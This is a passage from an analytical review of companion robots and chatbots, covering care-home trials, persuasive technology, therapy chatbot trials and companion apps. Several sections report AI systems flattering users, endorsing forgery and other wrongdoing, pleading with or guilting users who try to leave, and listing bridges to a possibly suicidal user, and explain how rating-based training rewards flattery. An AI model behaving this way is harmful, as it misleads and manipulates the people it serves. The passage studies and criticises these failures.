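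The Sharkeys were more worried about children. They quoted online reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, including one from a parent whose son called it "Kitty Mommy" and no longer asked to go to the park. They admitted they could not authenticate the reviews, and this one reads like satire. Their better argument drew on research into attachment, the bond between an infant and its main carer. A secure bond depends on a carer who understands the child's signals. A robot might respond promptly to crying, but it could not tell whether the child had lost a toy or suffered abuse. The Sharkeys concluded that a child left mostly to a robot would form an insecure attachment at best, and more probably a pathological one.

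Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledged that nobody could ethically run that experiment, so they extrapolated from children whose human carers were withdrawn, depressed or frightening. The extrapolation is reasonable for a child raised almost entirely by a robot, but it has little bearing on a child who has attentive parents and plays with a robot. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson agreed with many of their points but not with their main conclusion, and warned in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* that exaggerating a threat helps no more than trivialising it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* that they had meant to open a conversation among disciplines.

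Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher, added a danger that does not depend on false belief or absent relatives. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, he imagined a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses its owner's affection to sell products. Empathy or guilt might restrain a human friend, but the robot would feel neither. He thought that machines able to exploit human emotions might even destroy whole societies. He proposed building robots that could have feelings of their own, which would make Sparrow's first premise false but would not obviously stop the hacker. A later paper he co-wrote, *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), was more measured and recommended rethinking these relationships to keep the benefits of attachment while limiting the risks.

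### What the critics predicted

Most of the critics' predictions came without a deadline. The table gives those that events or experiments could in principle check.

| Made | By | Prediction | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Turkle | Children who understand computers better may give them less philosophical importance | Later generations |
| 2006 | Turkle | Simulation comes to seem natural and authenticity loses its value | Several generations |
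| 2006 | Sparrow and Sparrow | Robots play no significant part in lifting, washing or fetching for old people | Near-to-medium future |
| 2006 | Sparrow and Sparrow | Where robots do enter care, managers cut staff and residents have less human contact | None |
| 2006 | Sparrow and Sparrow | People who are not deceived about a robot get no large or lasting benefit from it | None |
| 2006 | Sparrow and Sparrow | Older people who have heard from experts on both sides reject most caring roles for robots | None |
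| 2010 | Sharkey and Sharkey | Care robots can hold superficially convincing conversations with young children | 2015 to 2020 |
| 2010 | Sharkey and Sharkey | Children whom robots bring up almost alone develop insecure or disordered attachment | None |
| By 2011 | Scheutz | Someone could use a robot's bond with its owner to sell things | None |

### What happened in care homes

Early trials of robot pets mostly found that they helped. *Granny and the robots* describes several that used AIBO, a robot dog. Kanamori and colleagues found in 2002 that older people who had regular sessions with AIBO became less lonely and rated their quality of life higher. In 2008, Banks and colleagues compared visits from AIBO, visits from a living dog and no visits at all in long-term care homes. AIBO reduced loneliness as much as the living dog did.

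These results count against Sparrow's claim that a robot pet would not increase an isolated person's well-being, at least if a loneliness score is a fair measure of well-being. He could answer that the scores measure how people feel, while his point was about whether the feeling is worth having. The Sharkeys made the more practical objection that the 2008 trial compared the robot with nothing, and almost any attention might be better than nothing. They wanted to see the robot compared with a visitor who held the resident's hand and chatted.

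They also doubted that the effect would last. The director of a Japanese care home told Reuters in 2007 that residents had liked ifbot, a talking robot, for about a month. It then spent most of two years in a corner, and the director said stuffed animals were more popular. The Sparrows suspected that many AIBOs were lying in cupboards too. Some owners, however, still described their AIBO as one of the family and played with it for about an hour on a typical day. But they were enthusiasts who had chosen to buy a robot, unlike the care-home residents.

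Paro, a robot seal, provides the most direct evidence on human contact. In one trial, care home residents who spent time with Paro became less lonely than a control group. They also talked to one another more when Paro was present than when the home's dog was, or when neither was. Turkle, too, found that Paro gave people in nursing homes something to talk about. In these settings the robot seems to have prompted conversation between people, the opposite of what the critics feared. But staff or researchers had brought it in as an extra activity, whereas the Sparrows were worried about managers bringing in robots to save money. Turkle also noticed that many relatives found it easier to leave a parent playing with a robot than staring at a wall. That could mean that they made shorter visits or only that they felt less guilty about leaving, and it would take a record of their visits to tell which.

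Robots had no chance to replace staff on a large scale, because robot care hardly spread. In 2009 a Japanese official had expected robot nurses to be serving the elderly within five years, and one American company had predicted that its sales of elder-care robots would reach $8.3 billion by 2014. But around 2020, people had still barely begun to use social robots in most of the settings that worried ethicists. Sparrow's later essay *Robots in aged care* notes that one can criticise the whole project by pointing out how far the technology is from making it plausible. On this point the Sparrows' scepticism about the machines proved more accurate than their fears. It is still unclear what managers would do if robots were cheap and capable.

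Convincing machine conversation arrived a little later than the Sharkeys forecast, with the language models of the early 2020s, and it came mainly through phones and computers rather than robots. Sony, by contrast, had sold only about 90,000 AIBO robot dogs by 2002 and announced in 2006 that it would discontinue them. None of Sparrow's five premises requires a body, so his argument applies to companion chatbots as well as robot dogs. The Sparrows' prediction about staff applies less easily to chatbots, which cannot wash anyone or clean a room. If a chatbot displaces human company, it will do so mainly by taking up its user's time and attention.

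## The consumer-protection view: sellers will exploit the bond

In the consumer-protection view, the danger comes less from the machine than from the seller's incentives. A company that earns more when people talk longer has a reason to take up their time and attention. Scheutz had imagined a hacker using a robot's bond with its owner to sell things. Researchers who studied computers as tools of persuasion thought this kind of exploitation didn't require a hacker, because the company that sells the machine already controls it and profits from it.

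### Flattery that people know is empty

In *Silicon sycophants*, Stanford researchers Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people respond to flattery from a computer. They had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each person either sincere praise, flattery that the person knew was unrelated to their performance, or generic comments. The flattered group felt better than the generic group, thought they had performed better, and liked both the interaction and the computer more. Their responses were similar to those of the people who received sincere praise.

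The experiment was small, and it recorded what people said about a single session, not what they did afterwards. Fogg and Nass (1997) looked at behaviour in a companion experiment, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, and found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one. They also worked longer and did better work for the computer that had helped them.

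BJ Fogg, the first author of both papers, went on to found a laboratory for "persuasive technology" at Stanford. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviour. In Affective Design's *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*, he recalled that people at a conference had asked whether he should be doing such research, while others had refused to believe that computers could change anyone's attitudes. He thought the Tamagotchi was a better answer to the sceptics than his experiments, because parents saw their own children cry when the toy died.

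### What designers owe the people they persuade

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, asked who is to blame when a persuasive machine does harm. If a slot machine with a gripping story entices people to gamble away their savings, they wrote, the responsibility lies with its makers and buyers, and partly with the gambler, but not with the machine. They proposed judging a design by its makers' motives, its methods and its outcomes. They held makers responsible for unintended outcomes if these were reasonably predictable.

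"Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology" proposes eight principles, including a rule against misinforming users in order to persuade them. People watch for dishonesty from a car salesman, but they do not expect it from a machine and have no instinct for detecting it. Another principle requires makers to disclose their motives and methods, except where disclosure would seriously undermine "an otherwise ethical goal". That exception is too generous, since few companies would describe their own goals as unethical. The "golden" principle forbids makers to persuade anyone of something the makers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

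Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also collected deliberately sinister designs from students. One was My Secret Pal, a doll that would tell children its secrets to get them to share their own, which their parents could later search. A companion chatbot collects secrets more easily than the doll would, because people volunteer them.

Fogg's *Persuasive Technology* (2003) listed six advantages that computers have over human persuaders: they are persistent, allow anonymity, can handle huge volumes of data, can use many modalities (such as text and sound), run software that can scale, and can be everywhere. One of the book's ethical concerns is that computers can affect people's emotions but cannot be affected by them. Scheutz later made this imbalance the centre of his warning about robots.

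Fogg used to believe that the best human persuaders would always beat the best computers. He later told Affective Design that he had changed his mind, at least for some settings. He thought websites were building a "persuasion profile" of each customer. If a shopper ignores new releases but buys a book that a friend recommended, the site can record that friends' recommendations work on that shopper, then use that information again and sell it. Companies told him they stored such data only in aggregate. He did not believe them, but his only reason was that individual data were too valuable not to collect.

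The field did not settle where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Shortly before the field's ninth international conference, Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* still listed this among the "lingering ethical questions".

### The warning reaches language models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its language about losing control of "digital minds" drew most of the attention, but many signers had more ordinary worries. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signers, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them, most of whom did not expect an apocalypse.

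Several commentators feared manipulation and attachment. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said algorithms already choose what people read to maximize profit. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said people had not changed since ELIZA but AI had become more powerful. Camilo Rojas of MIT objected to products that presented ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches and a careless remark from one can hurt. He thought these systems did not need human-like qualities.

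The interviews show what worried some signers, but not how common those worries were among experts. Most of the people who spoke of profit did not speak of attachment. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who also signed, linked the two concerns. He said that the companies building language models were competing extremely intensely and feared that the winner would take everything. Such companies have a strong reason to give users whatever they like best.

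### How training can reward flattery

Training a chatbot on people's judgments of its replies can produce flattery that nobody asked for. A common version of the process has five steps:

1. The company takes a language model that has already learned from text and trains it further on examples of good replies.
2. People rate the model's replies. Some are paid to compare two replies to the same message, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
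3. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these ratings to predict how much people would like any new reply. Its prediction is a score.
4. The language model writes replies to many messages, and the training process adjusts it so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
5. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, agreement raises the score, so the trained model agrees more. The same goes for warmth.

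Suppose a user writes, "I've put all my savings into one company. Its shares have risen for three years, so they're safe, aren't they?" A pleasant but false reply is "Yes, three good years show that you chose a safe company." A truthful reply, which the user would not welcome, is "No, a share that has risen for three years can still lose most of its value." Imagine that 60 out of 100 raters prefer the false reply.

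A standard reward model turns that preference into a score gap equal to the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. In the usual mathematical treatment, training then multiplies the odds of the false reply by e^(0.41/β), where a smaller β means the company lets the model move further from its earlier behavior. Suppose the model can give only these two replies and at first gives the false one 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. With β at 1, the share of false replies rises to 27%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, the odds become roughly 14 to 1, and the model gives the false reply about 94% of the time.

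The numbers are invented, and real companies also use scores that reward accuracy. But the arithmetic shows how a mild preference among raters can become a model's nearly constant behaviour. A company can therefore produce a flatterer without anyone there wanting one, if it wants high ratings and trusts them too much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

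The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the clicks probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

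A small change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a true reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the clicks score the flattering one 2 points above the true one. If the clicks have a fifth of the total weight, the true reply scores higher by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), but if they have two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.2. These weights are also invented, but such a shift fits OpenAI's description.

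OpenAI had chances to catch the problem. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it specifically. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

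OpenAI's account supports only part of the warning. It describes a company that mistook approval for benefit, and contains no sign that anyone set out to make users dependent or keep them talking for money. A company explaining its own failure would be unlikely to volunteer such a motive, so the omission doesn't rule it out. But by the 1999 standard the motive is not decisive. The outcome was reasonably predictable, because Fogg and Nass had shown 28 years earlier that people like a computer more when it flatters them, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger.

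OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and to add tests for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Sycophancy beyond one update

Other evidence shows that the problem extends beyond one bad update. A Stanford team led by Myra Cheng (2025) compared chatbots' advice with people's, using posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The team chose posts in which most human readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. The models endorsed those users' actions in 51% of cases on average, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. They also endorsed 47% of a set of deceptive, immoral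 or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The team then tested the effect on people in two experiments (Fortune, 2026). In one, 1,605 participants imagined they had written one of the posts and read either a flattering reply or one based on the human verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who received flattering replies were less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also trusted the replies more and were more likely to say they would return for similar advice (Stanford Report, 2026).

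Cheng's team concluded that users' preferences create "perverse incentives" for people to rely on flattering models and for companies to train them. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed compares the result to social media, which also keeps people engaged by learning what each person responds to. The team's experiments support only part of this comparison, because they show that flattery makes people want to come back but not that any company has used it for that purpose.

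The human benchmark also deserves some caution, because strangers on Reddit have no reason to be kind, and a friend who heard only one side of a quarrel might take that side too. The 47% figure is harder to excuse, because a good friend would not usually endorse forgery. A group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubts that the verdict against sycophancy is complete. The group is measuring how sycophantic today's leading models are and how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. Without such results for the models of late 2026, it is unclear how well the companies' corrections have worked.

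### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

When a chatbot pleads with a user who wants to leave, this is harder to explain as an attempt to please than flattery is. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six of the most downloaded companion apps. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

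For the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the authors classified them. Across five of the six apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

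Some of the replies counted as manipulative are mild. In about a third of them, the chatbot told users that they were leaving too soon, as a polite host might. Without that category, roughly a quarter of all replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative, including pleas not to abandon the chatbot and descriptions of it physically holding the user back.

The team next tested whether these lines work on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the average results of both experiments.

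| Type of reply | Example | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something more | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | Jessie grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
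| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral one. The relative increases were large, but even the most effective reply added only about 80 seconds. Among 250 participants who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite. One told the chatbot to try again after eight that evening.

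When the team repeated the test of the "one more thing" line with 1,160 people, those who received it were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but did not expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than the others did. Enjoyment therefore does not explain why people stayed. This is decent evidence of manipulation, at least where the chatbot has nothing further to tell, whereas a person who says "one more thing" usually has something to add.

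The study offers less evidence about exploiting a bond than its title suggests. The participants had only just met Jessie, guilt did not explain why they stayed, and the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. The tactic seems to exploit curiosity and good manners, which people bring to any conversation. Long-term users may be far more vulnerable, but the experiments did not test this. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) cites an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, and guilt might well work on those users.

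The seller's role is also uncertain. On several of the apps, users create the characters, so a line about grabbing someone's arm may come from how one of them wrote a jealous boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues list other possible causes, including developers' instructions and side effects of training, and say that future research needs to separate them. Flourish's clean record at least shows that a company can avoid such replies.

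### Would a subscription business protect its users?

A defender of the companies can argue that they have good reason to restrain themselves. A firm that sells monthly subscriptions needs customers to renew, and people tend to cancel things that make them miserable. If so, subscription firms earn more over time when their products are good for users, and advertising is the business model to worry about because it earns money from every extra minute of use. OpenAI's promise to favour long-term satisfaction follows similar reasoning.

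The farewell study gives this argument some support. Neediness and physical restraint sharply raised people's intention to quit, so a company that relied on them would risk losing customers. OpenAI also had to withdraw its flattering update within days, after a backlash. But manipulation rates in the audit did not divide neatly by business model. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet the first two had the highest rates and Chai had the lowest of the five. The sample is too small to prove much either way.

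The argument works best against tactics that users notice. The "one more thing" line kept people longest without raising their intention to quit. Flattery has the same advantage for a seller, because Cheng's participants trusted the flattering model more and expected to return to it. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of welfare when the product is comfort. A dependent customer renews as reliably as a contented one, and a companion that helped a lonely subscriber make friends might lose the subscription. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) reports that families suing OpenAI and Character.AI allege that chatbots encouraged isolation, though these allegations of harm are not evidence of a commercial motive.

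In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas accepts that users may abandon an app once they detect manipulation. He is more worried about tactics they do not detect, and suggests that regulators define which of those are acceptable.

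## The defenders' view: these machines help, and the alarm is an old one

Critics tend to compare talking machines with a good friend, an attentive son or a skilled therapist, but many defenders start with someone who has none of these. They argue that this person's choice is between a machine and nobody, so even a machine that helps a little is worth having. Other defenders point out that people gave much the same warnings about radio and television. Clinical trials can test whether the machines help, while the strength of the second argument depends on how closely chatbots resemble radio and television.

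### A machine or nobody

The medical argument is as old as ELIZA. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed treating patients through typed conversation with a program. Khullar's *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?* quotes its forecast that one computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". Colby and his colleagues expected therapists to keep their jobs and help design and run the system, which would let them reach far more people than they could by seeing patients one at a time.

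Colby, PARRY's author, was thinking of state psychiatric hospitals. The writer Pamela McCorduck, who knew Colby's work at Stanford, recalls in a memoir excerpted by the Computer History Museum that patients there might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky. When Weizenbaum said that humans should be listening to the troubles of other humans, Colby answered that nobody was available to listen. Colby had already responded to the charge of dehumanization in 1967, nine years before Weizenbaum's book. He wrote that it was dehumanizing to "herd" thousands of patients into hospitals, and that computers might help to rehumanize them, according to *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982).

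This is a strong reply to anyone who would have banned the machine and left the hospital as it was, but it is weaker as a general defence because it takes the shortage of therapists as given. Selmi and colleagues cite an economic argument that mental health care is "pretechnological" because a highly skilled craftsman does the whole job, and that technology would let less skilled workers with better tools do more of it for less money. This is hard to reconcile with Colby's assurance about therapists' jobs, and it is close to what the Sparrows feared from care home managers. If a hospital buys a program because it has too few therapists and then stops trying to hire more, the program has helped to prolong the shortage that justified buying it.

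But the shortage was real. John Greist, a Wisconsin psychiatrist who worked with Selmi, told Psychiatric Times that fewer than 10% of people could see the best behaviour therapists. His team's program for obsessive-compulsive disorder improved symptoms at least as much as medication, but substantially less than those therapists could.

Colby's argument also requires the machine to do some good. His first programs let people type whatever they liked, but almost everyone who tried them became annoyed or frustrated because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions.

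### A program called MORTON

Paulette Selmi, then a doctoral student, avoided this problem by limiting what the patient could say. She and her colleagues chose cognitive behaviour therapy, which teaches that moods come from thoughts and that the negative thoughts of depressed people are almost always distorted. Patients learn to notice such thoughts and challenge them. Much of this is instruction, so a computer could deliver it through examples and multiple-choice questions.

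The program introduced itself as MORTON and called patients by their first names. In one lesson, a boss yells at an employee, who thinks, "I can't do anything right!" The patient chooses whether the employee will feel anxious, depressed or angry, and is praised for choosing "depressed". Then the boss yells at an employee who thinks the boss has a nerve. If the patient chooses "depressed" again, MORTON explains that this employee would be angry, and that different thoughts about the same event produce different feelings. MORTON's friendly introduction relied a little on the ELIZA effect, but the lesson did not, because a patient could learn it while regarding MORTON as a talking textbook.

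*Computer-administered cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (1990) reports a trial in which Selmi's team randomly assigned volunteers with major or minor depression to six sessions with the program, the same kind of therapy with a human therapist, or a waiting list. Both treated groups improved significantly more than the waiting list and were still ahead two months later. They did not differ from each other at either point.

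McCarthy had asked what would be wrong with a machine that cured people, and MORTON seemed to help. But the trial had only 36 patients, 12 in each group. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between two of them is about 0.8 standard deviations either way, which is a large difference by the usual conventions in psychology. The therapist could have been considerably better than MORTON without the trial detecting it. The evidence that the program worked better than waiting is much firmer than the evidence that it matched a therapist.

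The trial also bears on Weizenbaum's fear that machine therapy would damage patients' view of themselves. One of its measures, the Automatic Thoughts Questionnaire, measures how often people have negative thoughts, many of them about their own worth. MORTON's patients improved on it more than patients on the waiting list did and, as far as the trial could tell, at least as much as the therapist's patients. The questionnaire did not measure whether patients came to see themselves as objects, but the result is some evidence against Weizenbaum.

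MORTON did not fill the gap in care. *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression* notes that clinicians do not use it because its software used only text and nobody updated it. Colby returned to the field in 1990 with a program that combined written lessons on depression with a simulated conversation between therapist and patient.

### Computer therapy in British general practice

By 2009, official British guidelines endorsed computerized therapy as an early treatment for depression, largely because of trials led by the programs' developers. The health service also paid for an independent trial, REEACT, which recruited 691 adults with symptoms of depression from 83 general practices (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015, *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*). Everyone received the usual care from their doctor. One of the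 three groups also received the commercial program Beating the Blues, and another received the free program MoodGYM. Both groups got weekly phone calls encouraging them to use the programs.

The main outcome was the score on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more indicates a need for treatment. The percentages in the table are of patients who answered at each point.

| | Beating the Blues | MoodGYM | Usual care alone |
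|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 210 | 242 | 239 |
| Sessions completed by the median patient | 2 of 8 | 1 of 6 | None offered |
| Still depressed at 4 months | 50% | 49% | 44% |
| Still depressed at 12 months | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Still depressed at 24 months | 42% | 34% | 39% |

Neither program beat usual care at four months, when the researchers expected the largest effect. MoodGYM did better than usual care at 12 months, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by 24 months. Over the two years, average depression scores in each program group were within a tenth of a standard deviation of those in the usual-care group.

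Gilbody and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to low use rather than a fault in the therapy. Fewer than one in five of those who started a program finished it. The distinction matters to a researcher studying whether the lessons work, but less to a doctor deciding what to offer, because a course that most patients abandon will not help them much. Knowles, Lovell and colleagues (2015) interviewed 36 of the patients for *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care*. Some could not accept therapy without personal contact, while others liked the anonymity and flexibility.

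But REEACT did not test Colby's comparison. Its control patients had a doctor, about five in six had medication for depression, and they were free to seek counselling. About 19% reported using computerized therapy anyway. The trial therefore shows that these programs added little to ordinary care, but not what they would do for someone who had no care at all.

It also did not test anything like a conversation. Neither program gave patients individual feedback, and the people who phoned patients were technicians who dealt with motivation and computer trouble. *Computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy for depression* (Wright, Owen and Richards, 2019) pooled trials of such programs and found relatively large benefits when a clinician or other helper gave modest support. Patients who worked through a program alone benefited considerably less. This is a problem for Colby's argument, which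 mainly concerns people who have no helper.

### Therabot and the trials of 2026

A language model might solve the problem of boredom, because it can answer what a patient actually says. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist there, began work on such a program, Therabot, in 2019. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes it as the first generative chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. Heinz imagines a patient taking Therabot along as a guide when facing a feared situation between sessions.

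The Therabot trial randomly assigned 210 adults who had, or were at high risk of, depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot on their phones while the rest waited for access. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average and that users trusted the program about as much as they would a mental health professional. They used it for more than six hours on average.

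The 51% figure overstates the program's effect. After eight weeks, the average depression score had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group, but it had also fallen by 4.2 points in the waiting-list group, which received no treatment. About half of the Therabot group's drop would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to enter trials when they feel especially bad, and many then improve.

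What remained was still impressive. The researchers reported an effect on depression of between 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations, so the typical Therabot user ended up better off than about 80% of the people who waited. The weak point is the comparison with a waiting list. People on it knew they were getting nothing, and almost any attention might have helped, which was also the Sharkeys' complaint about the robot-dog trials.

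Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made a more demanding comparison by randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot's users did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

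Pooling trials reduces that problem. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026, which combined 20 trials. Generative chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.21 standard deviations, about a quarter of the effect in the Therabot trial. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.41, and a stricter calculation widened it to include zero. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients for more than three months.

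One longer trial had discouraging results. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year. Offering a chatbot to everyone in a group is a harder test than giving one to volunteers with a diagnosis, because many of the mothers may have had little distress to reduce.

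The best estimate at the end of 2026 is therefore a small benefit for depression, which could turn out to be nothing. A defender can fairly reply that small benefits add up. An effect of 0.21 moves the typical user from the middle of the comparison group to about the 58th percentile, and a chatbot costs little and has no waiting list. But this argument holds only if the chatbot is safe, and Yesil notes that the trials reported very little about safety.

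### Why these results do not carry over to a general chatbot

Most people who now confide in chatbots use ChatGPT or something like it, not Therabot. Heinz and his colleagues distinguished Therabot from companion chatbots, which they warned "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025).

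Therabot differed from a general chatbot in three ways that could each matter. Clinicians had helped write the example conversations it learned from, the researchers chose who could take part, and staff read the conversations and contacted users when a message suggested danger or the program had given bad advice. The trial therefore measured the software together with the staff's supervision, which a person using a general chatbot alone does not have.

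Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and other universities looked at what the software does without such help. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), they tested language models and commercial therapy chatbots against standards from guidelines for human therapists. In one test, the user mentions just losing a job and then asks about tall bridges. A therapist would notice a possible risk of suicide, but some of the chatbots expressed sympathy and then listed bridges. The models also expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression.

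The messages were staged, so they show that a chatbot can fail badly but not how often real users encounter such failures. The models were also older than those of late 2026. Still, the failures are obviously connected to the training described earlier, which teaches a general chatbot to give people what they ask for, even when a therapist would need to recognize the request as a symptom.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes later research in which chatbots showed remarkable empathy in therapy sessions but struggled to adapt particular techniques to the individual. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) discusses a review published that August, which covered 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review catalogued 22 types of harm but concluded that the effect of problems such as sycophancy on users remains unclear. It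 also found no clear rate at which these problems occur, a figure that both defenders and critics lack.

The safer kind of product has had trouble staying on the market. Woebot, a chatbot built by psychologists, used replies its staff had written in advance, so it could not improvise a dangerous answer. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration, which had not yet worked out how to regulate the language models Woebot wanted to adopt.

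A companion app can avoid that obstacle by not claiming to treat anything. Holohan and Müller (2024) observe in *Beyond humanism* that marketing and regulation often determine whether a chatbot counts as a companion or a mental health product, since only a product that promises treatment needs approval. If so, a rule meant to protect patients can leave them with products that nobody has tested. Some American states have since restricted AI therapy, which may give companies more reason to avoid claiming that their apps treat anything.

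### Why people choose a machine

Many people who talk to machines could talk to a person but prefer not to. Warner Slack, a physician at Harvard Medical School, had studied this preference since the 1960s. *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, his review published in 2000, describes patients in treatment for alcoholism who found it easier to report heavy drinking to a computer than to a psychiatrist. In other studies, people were more likely to tell a computer about impotence, losing a job or attempting suicide. Potential blood donors also reported more HIV-related risk factors in a computer interview than through the Red Cross's usual methods.

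Slack and his brother Charles wondered whether talking helps even when nobody understands, so they wrote a program that ran a tape recorder and prompted people to speak aloud about their emotional problems. In a controlled study, talking to the computer lowered anxiety scores and heart rate more than thinking quietly did. Slack called the computer "noncomprehending as a listener". The result is good evidence against Sparrow's premise that a machine can comfort people only if they believe it has feelings.

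Holohan and Müller make this point philosophically, arguing that calling a user's relationship with a companion chatbot a delusion presumes the user is ignorant, when most of these chatbots advertise that they are artificial and their users know it. They also think Weizenbaum's story of his secretary didn't allow for the possibility that people were enjoying themselves, or even getting better.

The logs of Microsoft's chatbot Zo complicate that picture. Zo, a relative of XiaoIce with the persona of a 21-year-old woman, chatted with more than a million people between 2016 and 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 of them and sorted their motives into seven main types and 18 narrower ones. Some users talked with Zo for hours at a time. Others came to make trouble, including 4chan members who worked together to make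 Zo say offensive things. About a quarter of the sample tried Zo briefly and left.

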